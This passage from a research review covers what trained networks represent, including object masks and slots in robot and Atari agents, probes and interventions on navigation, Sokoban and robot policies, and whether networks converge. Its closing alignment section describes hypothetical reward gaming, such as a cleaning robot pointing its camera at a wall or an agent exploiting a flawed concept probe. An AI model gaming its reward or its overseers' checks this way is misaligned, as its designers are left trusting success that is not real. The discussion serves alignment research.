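Blüml and colleagues also tested a simpler use of objects. Their system detects the objects in each frame, blanks out everything else and gives the result to an ordinary image network. The network receives no list of objects, so it has to learn which patch is the ball. When the objects kept their original appearance, it scored 20 against the lazy opponent and 21 against the invisible one. The researchers therefore reject Delfosse and colleagues' claim that avoiding the shortcut requires extracting explicit properties of objects.

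In another version, filled rectangles replaced the objects, leaving the agent with little more than an occupancy grid. The agent averaged about 11 against the lazy opponent, but its results ranged from −2 to 20. Information about which space was filled was evidently enough to play well only in some runs.

To explain why hiding the background stops an agent from following a paddle it can still see, Blüml and colleagues propose that networks learn whichever useful feature is easiest to extract. Image networks are biased towards things that are close together, and the ball touches the agent's own paddle when it bounces. With the background hidden, the ball may therefore become the easier feature to extract. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

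Blanking out the background can also remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, a plane flies along a river, and the masks hid the river. The masked agents still matched the pixel agent in the normal game, at about 8,000 points. When the river was altered, the pixel agent scored 6,689 and the masked agents between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents could not see the banks, so they had probably learned the river's usual course from experience.

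Masking has had a large effect in grasping. In *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on 250 toys made by randomly joining up to five balls, blocks, cylinders and rings. They tested it on everyday objects it had never grasped. Their encoder takes a mask of the object to be grasped and prevents the patches inside the mask from using information from patches outside it. It then averages the patches inside. The result is a single vector, as in a whole-scene encoder, but everything in it comes from one object and its position in the image.

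In simulation, the researchers replaced this step with standard alternatives and left the rest of the network unchanged. After training on 2,500 demonstrations, the policies tried to grasp each of 65 objects 16 times.

| How the encoder summarises the image | Success |
|---|---|
| Average over the target object only | 80% |
| Learned weighting of all patches | 52% |
| Special summary vector for the whole image | 50% |
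| Average over all patches | 41% |

This is a well-controlled comparison, but the mask both removed the background and identified which object to grasp, so the controller never had to find the object or distinguish it from anything else. In simulation the mask was perfect, and on the real robots it came from SAM 2, a large pretrained network that outlines objects and tracks them through video.

The masked policy's success hardly depended on how closely an object resembled the toys. It grasped 76 per cent of the objects most like a toy and 82 per cent of those least like one. Kirsh doubted that a robot could store a grasp for every kind of object, and this policy evidently works without doing so.

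Massive pretraining can make up for the lack of a mask. On a real arm, the toy-trained policy succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts. π0-FAST, a general robot model pretrained on a large collection of robot demonstrations, succeeded in 62 per cent before training on the toys and 77 per cent after it. But on a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands, which π0-FAST had probably not encountered in pretraining, the toy-trained policy succeeded in 33 of 65 attempts and π0-FAST in 17.

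Niu and colleagues stress that their policy has only 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with π0-FAST's 3 billion. But the 86 million excludes the pretrained image encoder and SAM 2, so their policy also relied on a good deal of earlier learning.

### Slots on a robot arm

Slots must separate the objects without a supplied mask, so they are a harder test of whether dividing a scene into objects helps a robot. Chapin and colleagues (2025) compared slots with two encoders that produce one vector for the whole scene. DINO is a general image network, and R3M learned from first-person videos filmed by people. A simulated arm learned each of three tasks from 2,000 demonstrations, using one camera and no information about its joint positions. The encoders did not change while the arm learned.

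| Task and test | R3M | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target, familiar conditions | 88% | 69% |
| Push, other objects in new colours | 26% | 55% |
| Push, new background | 70% | 60% |
| Push, other objects in new sizes | 76% | 56% |
| Pick up a cube and hold it at a set position, familiar conditions | 0% | 56% |

DINO failed at every task, and no encoder could put the cube in a bin. R3M was better at pushing, except when the surrounding objects changed colour. In the picking task, it usually grasped the cube but released it in the wrong place.

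The slot encoder had the important advantage of being pretrained on images from these same tasks, whereas DINO and R3M were pretrained on other data, so the results don't separate the effect of the slots from the effect of familiar images. The slot encoder was also about 25 times smaller, which makes its success more impressive, but it may not have needed to be large because it had already seen the right cubes and table. DINO's complete failure on the easy pushing task also suggests that it was a poor match for this setup.

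*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, came closer to doing so. It added slot attention to DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, and compared the result with DINOv2 alone. DINOv2 gives the controller 196 patches, which the slot version condenses into ten slots. The tests covered two sets of simulated tasks and four tasks on a real arm, including putting cans in a bin and a screwdriver in a drawer. The table shows success rates when the researchers changed the scene after training. Theia combines what several large image networks have learned and, like DINOv2, provides 196 patches.

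| Encoder | Simulation: added objects | Simulation: new textures | Simulation: new lighting | Real arm: added objects | Real arm: new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOv2 with slots | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 with slots, trained on robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |
| Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |

Adding slots to the same network helped with new textures and lighting, and more than tripled success on the real arm. This is the best evidence here that dividing the scene helps. But the slot layer had some extra training on ordinary photographs, and the controller received ten vectors instead of 196. With only 50 demonstrations for each real task, a shorter input could be easier to learn from, regardless of what it contained. The study did not include a version that condensed the patches into ten vectors without competition,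 which would have tested this.

The choice of pretraining videos also affected success. Slots pretrained on a single collection of robot videos gave success rates of 26 to 45 per cent on the real arm, depending on the collection. Pretraining the same slot design on a mixture of three collections raised the rate to 56 per cent.

In familiar conditions, whole-scene features often did as well as slots. On the real arm, an older image network called ResNet-50 did about as well as the best slot encoder until the scene changed. In simulated kitchens and offices with many objects, slots did as well as the best patch-based encoders or slightly better. Slots were mainly better at handling changes in appearance.

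Added objects caused the most trouble for slots, because a fixed number of slots suits only scenes with about the right number of objects. With only ten slots, features of a new object can leak into the slot that holds the target or the gripper, so the controller gets a mixture of the two. Chapin and colleagues varied the number of slots in the robot-trained encoder and trained a new controller each time. Success among added objects rose from 34 per cent with four slots to 46 per cent with ten and 60 per cent with 20. But with more than ten slots, success in the familiar scenes fell from 76 to about 61 per cent, probably because the encoder split useful objects into parts and gave the controller more vectors to process.

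The researchers also tried giving the robot a separate description of each object outlined by a segmentation network, but it failed to learn the tasks. They had deliberately included only each object's appearance, not its position, and the outlines were unstable from frame to frame. A robot can't reach for an object without knowing where it is, so this is weak evidence against segmentation in general. The failure is consistent with the Atari results, where the benefit of supplying objects depended on how their positions were described.

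### Planning with slots

Slots might be more useful to an agent that predicts what objects will do. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built an agent called ObjectZero that plans with a world model made of slots. It predicts the next state of slot i from the slot itself, the action a and the combined influence of all the other slots:

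next s_i = node(s_i, a, Σ_{j≠i} edge(s_i, s_j, a))

The edge network calculates how slot j affects slot i, and the node network combines the effects. The agent uses this model to simulate possible actions, running more simulations of the promising ones, and then acts.

ObjectZero is built on EfficientZeroV2, a planning agent that represents the whole scene together, so the two are easy to compare. In one task, a robot finger had to touch a target without touching other objects first. In the other, a robot arm had to lift a block. ObjectZero learned the reaching task faster than several other agents, including some that used slots without planning, and did slightly better at lifting than DreamerV3, another agent with a whole-scene world model. But it only roughly matched EfficientZeroV2 on both tasks, even though its slot encoder had already learned from images of each environment.

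The choice of tasks may partly explain why slots gave no advantage over EfficientZeroV2. There is only one block to lift, so a model of how objects affect one another is of little use. The researchers also didn't test the agents with new colours, textures or numbers of objects, and slots had helped most on the robot arm when appearance changed. More objects would also make planning require more computation, because the model processes every ordered pair of slots. Going from 10 slots to 20 raises the number of pairs from 90 to 380.

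## What trained networks represent without being told to

EfficientZeroV2 has no slots, but it may have learned to separate the objects by itself, or it may succeed without separating them. Researchers can't tell which from its scores or design, so they have to record a network's internal activity and, where they can, alter it.

### Reading a network's activity, then changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that brakes a simulated car represents the colour of the car ahead. The usual procedure has four steps.

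1. Run the network on many approaches, recording its internal activity and the colour of the car each time.
2. Train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the colour from the activity, and test it on new approaches.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the raw image, or on the activity of an identical network with random weights, and compare the results.
4. Change the activity so that the probe's answer switches from red to blue, and see whether the braking changes. An equally large change in a random direction serves as the comparison.

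The third step guards against a probe that works out the answer by itself. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in the image, and a powerful enough probe can extract the colour from it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, for networks that process language, in which every word is given an arbitrary label and the probe is trained on those labels. If the probe learns them almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

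The fourth step is needed because a network may not use everything that a probe can read. Suppose two of its units have activities a = D + c and b = D − c, where D is the required deceleration and c is 1 for a red car and −1 for a blue one. The network sets the brake to (a + b)/2, which is D. A probe can identify the colour by subtracting b from a, but the colour has no effect on the braking because c cancels out. When D is 4, for example, a red car gives activities of 5 and 3. Swapping them changes the probe's answer to blue but leaves the brake at 4.

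A crude intervention can also mislead. Switching off unit a sets the brake to 1.5 for the red car and 2.5 for the blue one, so colour now affects the braking. This happens only because the researcher has broken the cancellation.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because it may have been trained to detect the wrong thing. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on the board game Othello. Simple probes recovered the state of the board much more accurately when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "theirs" than when they were labelled "black" and "white".

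### Maps in agents that cannot see

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained agents by reinforcement learning to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and could move 25 centimetres forward, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Their memory was a general-purpose recurrent network with nothing map-like in its design.

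In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95 per cent of the time, mostly by following walls. They scored 63 out of 100 for efficiency, where 100 means taking the shortest route every time. A hand-written program that headed for the goal and followed any wall in its way scored 46, even when given advance information about which way to turn. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded. They had no touch sensor, but whether the last action had caused a collision could be detected with 96 per cent accuracy by a probe using just 10 of the 3,072 numbers in memory.

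To look for a map in an agent's memory, the researchers trained a decoder to draw the free floor space around the agent's route from that memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area the two covered. The scores averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for an untrained network that followed the same routes.

The researchers also copied the memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent at the starting point, then trained the second agent to make the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85 for efficiency, 22 points more than the first. Only part of this gain came from the memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory came within 13 points of that score. The copied memory was just as useful for the trip back.

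The transplant is good evidence that the memory contains the layout in a usable form. But the researchers transplanted the whole memory at once, so the result doesn't show that agents navigate using the specific information the decoder extracts. The memory is also selective. Decoders were worse at recovering where an agent had been during detours that looped back on themselves, which an agent doesn't need to remember if its only task is to reach the goal. The decoded map is an occupancy grid and contains no objects.

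### Patches of the same object

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small square patches, gives each patch a vector and lets the patches exchange information over many layers. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the vectors x and y of two patches reveal that the patches belong to the same object. Their best probe calculates

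score = xᵀWy + b

where the probe learns W and b. The important feature is that it multiplies the two vectors. Suppose patches of one cat have the value 1 in some direction and patches of another cat have −1. Two patches of the same cat add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different cats add up to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates "same" from "different". The products are 1 and −1, which are easy to separate.

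Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of this baseline's errors that the probe removed.

| Network | Trained to | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for altered versions of an image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% | 42% |
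| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

The four networks have similar designs, so their differences probably come from training, though both the training objectives and the images differed. The DINOv2 signal reflects more than the kinds of thing in the picture, because the probe did better than one that compared the patches' classes. In a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, the middle layers increasingly distinguished each car from the others, while later layers increasingly represented all the red cars as one.

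To test whether the network uses this signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Giving every patch of an object that object's average signal raised the score to 37.0 per cent. They don't claim to have shown that binding causes better performance on other tasks. The drop would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the effect of shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of each vector.

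A high average can hide a good deal, because two patches picked from the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured how the answers varied with the distance d between patches of the same object. The probability of the answer "same" followed

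P = ae^(−d/λ) + c

For an early layer of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, and λ was about 5.5 patches. The probe was therefore slightly more likely to classify distant parts of one object as "different" than as "same". In another test, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects covering two to four patches to 61.6 per cent for those covering 64 or more. The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. CLIP showed a similar decay with distance, while MAE's signal was close to chance.

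The signal seems to depend heavily on whether two patches are close together and show the same kind of thing. This is enough to group many patches correctly, but it could also group two pedestrians walking side by side, whom a driver may need to treat as separate. The probes also used single photographs, so they couldn't test whether any representation of an object persists when it goes out of view.

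### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without a built-in world model or any instruction to plan. The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

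The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which side the agent would next step onto it. Probes of the agent's memory did far better than probes of the raw board. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

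The intervention used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The researchers altered the agent's memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as part of the plan. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of the same size. It pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent after random changes. The memory therefore contains a plan that guides the agent's actions.

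Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how such a network builds its plans. It has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers identified 59 channels that store routes. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 10.5 per cent when they did this to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 route channels chosen at random.

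The network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can form. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. This would probably not have worked if they had misunderstood what the weights do.

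The agent organises its plan by square, not by box. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a separate channel holds the second direction until the first box has passed. This lets the agent plan many moves ahead without recording which box is which. Any box can go on any target, so the agent doesn't need to track them individually.

### Probes of robot policies

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from nearly a million robot demonstrations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed all 33 layers of its language model while it controlled a simulated arm. In each of ten tasks, the arm had to pick up a particular black bowl and put it on a plate. The probes predicted facts such as whether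 the bowl was on the plate and whether the gripper was holding it, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most layers.

The probes' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues kept every fact that was true in 1 to 99 per cent of the training frames and did not balance the labels. If a fact is true 5 per cent of the time, always answering "false" is 95 per cent accurate. They also recorded only successful attempts, on tasks that used the same objects in nearly the same places, so a probe could often predict where the bowl was from how far the task had progressed. They used the probes to monitor the robot, and such monitoring can work even if the robot's policy doesn't use the information.

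In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) represented each state of the scene as a vector and tested whether probes of OpenVLA's inner layers could recover the difference between one state and the next. These probes did better than probes of the state vectors themselves, and there were hints that OpenVLA's ability to encode these differences grew with training. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. But a network about to move the gripper left presumably encodes that movement in its activity, which would help a probe predict the next state, so the probe could succeed even if the network had no information about what any other movement would do.

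*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a test that gets round this problem. Take a physical quantity ψ, such as the gripper's distance from the bowl, and any series of actions u that the robot might carry out. If F_u(x) is the state that u leads to from the present state x, the test is whether a probe that receives u and the network's activity can predict

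ψ(F_u(x))

Earlier probes predicted only ψ(x), the present value. The new test would still need a control, because the probe itself might add the movement to the gripper's present position.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a network represents the true state of a system by training it further on small sets of examples whose answers depend only on that state. If the network already represents the state, it should then give the same answer to any two inputs that share a state, and often give different answers when the states differ.

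Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' paths, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

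The test is a little unfair, because the force depends on a planet's own mass, but its orbit hardly does. A network trained only to predict positions therefore has little need to represent the mass. This can't explain the whole failure, though, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could compute directly from the positions.

In Othello, the moves played determine the board completely, so this problem does not arise. Networks trained on Othello games predicted legal moves about 90 per cent of the time or better, but on new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one.

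Yet in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues read the board from an Othello network's activity, and changed the network's predicted moves by editing that representation. The two results are compatible because a network may represent the whole board while further training draws mainly on whatever the network already uses to choose a move. The networks also could not keep only the set of legal moves. Two boards may allow the same moves now but different ones later, so a network that carries only a running memory has to store more, like the robot that had to count its steps.

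Vafa and colleagues also cite studies of networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic, which found "bags of heuristics" rather than a single coherent model. An arithmetic network might have one unit that boosts answers between 150 and 160 and another that boosts answers ending in 8. Together they produce 158, but neither unit adds the numbers. A large enough collection of such rules can be right nearly every time on familiar problems but work poorly on a new kind.

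### What the training rewards

These findings suggest that a network learns to represent something when its training score depends on doing so and no easier cue is enough. The blind agents are the clearest case. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, it memorised the shortest paths and succeeded every time there, but it failed every time in other houses. Memorised paths are useless to an agent trained across many houses. But the researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras, which had more information to build them from. They suggest that sight gives an agent simpler solutions, much as the opponent's paddle did in Pong.

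Long-term goals seem to matter in Sokoban, where a bad push can ruin the game many moves later. The agent's design probably also helped planning emerge, since its memory is laid out like the board and it performs several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether planning emerges more generally.

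The theorem about general agents predicts that an agent that can pursue many long goals will have learned how its actions change the world. OpenVLA is the closest to such an agent of the networks here, but the evidence that it has learned this is weak, and its tasks in these tests were short and similar.

Whether a network trained to predict things learns to represent objects depends on what it has to predict. MAE learns to fill in missing image patches, for which nearby colours and textures may often be enough, and it represents objects poorly. Training on video should do more to make a network keep track of hidden things, because a child who walks behind a van usually comes out again. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed networks pairs of videos, one possible and the other showing something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A network that had learned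 to predict features of missing parts of natural videos made larger errors on the impossible ones, which is consistent with an expectation that objects persist. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance, perhaps because small objects contribute too little to pixel error, as motorbikes did for CarFormer's slots.

### Whether networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training represent things more similarly as they become more capable, because all of them learn from the same world. They checked whether images that a vision network represents as similar have captions that a language model also represents as similar. Agreement rose with the ability of the language models but reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

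The later findings give the idea limited support. Four other Sokoban networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channel, but they shared a design and a task. DINOv2, CLIP and MAE all learned from photographs but differ greatly in how clearly they represent which patches belong to the same object. Huh and colleagues' measure couldn't detect such a difference, because two networks can represent the same pictures as similar even if only one of them separates the objects in those pictures.

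Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, argue that networks can't meaningfully converge on a representation of space unless they can encode rich perceptual detail. They note that models trained on both images and text still struggle with mental rotation and with taking another viewpoint. Their main argument comes from research on people who can't form mental images but still do well at mental rotation. Luo and colleagues think these people have detailed representations without being conscious of them. This interpretation is contested, and it is weak evidence about what artificial networks need.

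### Pointing a goal at a concept

Some proposals for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, depend on what networks represent. Designers can easily reward a system for its sensor readings, but people usually care about the things in the world that those readings are meant to track. A cleaning robot rewarded when its camera image shows no dirt could succeed by pointing the camera at the wall.

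One proposed remedy is to train a powerful world model, learn to interpret it, and find the internal states that stand for the things people care about. Designers could then build an agent whose goal refers to those states. Supporters argue that being able to interpret the world model would be enough for alignment, even if the system's plans and motives remained unreadable. They expect capable systems to have a suitable world model for three reasons:

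- Some ways of summarising the world are so efficient that any good learner should find them. Alignment researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis.
- A system that acts in many areas has to combine what it has learned. If someone plays chess against it while arguing with it, the argument affects the chess. This favours one shared model over many separate ones.
- Many parts of the system have to read the shared model, so its contents should have a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could read everything in it.

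A system can represent something without caring about it, just as someone can understand what a paperclip is without wanting to make any. The proposal allows for this, because designers would use the concept to define a new agent's goal and wouldn't expect the goal to arise by itself.

A more troubling possibility is that a system may divide up the world in several ways at once. It could contain several states that roughly match a human concept but differ in unusual cases, and it may not make some distinctions at all. Which distinctions it makes depends on how it was trained, so critics argue that designers can't expect to find good goals inside an arbitrary finished system.

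The experiments in this section support that objection. Suppose a designer wanted the Sokoban agent to put the box that started in the top left corner on a particular target. The known parts of the agent's plan are routes over squares, which would work equally well for any box. A designer who wanted the blind agent to return to a dead end it had explored might find that its memory no longer contained the place. Even supporters accept that a system trained to drive may have no use for information about aeroplanes.

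The evidence for a single shared model is also mixed. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a way to edit facts inside language models, which could make a model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. But the edited model didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome, though it should have if it kept everything about Rome in one place.

Even if the network represents the concept, designers need a probe that stays accurate when an agent searches for ways to satisfy it. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, ten of which would achieve the goal. A probe that accepts those ten and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the others will approve about 30 plans, about 20 of which will fail. If the failing plans are easier to carry out, as pointing a camera at the wall is easier than cleaning, the agent will tend to choose one of them. Critics of the proposal worry most about this kind of mistake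 because the scheme would appear to be working.

Supporters can reply that every network tested so far is small or narrowly trained, and that a far more capable system would need many more concepts. This is plausible for concepts that improve the system's predictions or actions. For other concepts, designers would have to choose training tasks that make them useful, then intervene on the system to check that it had learned them.
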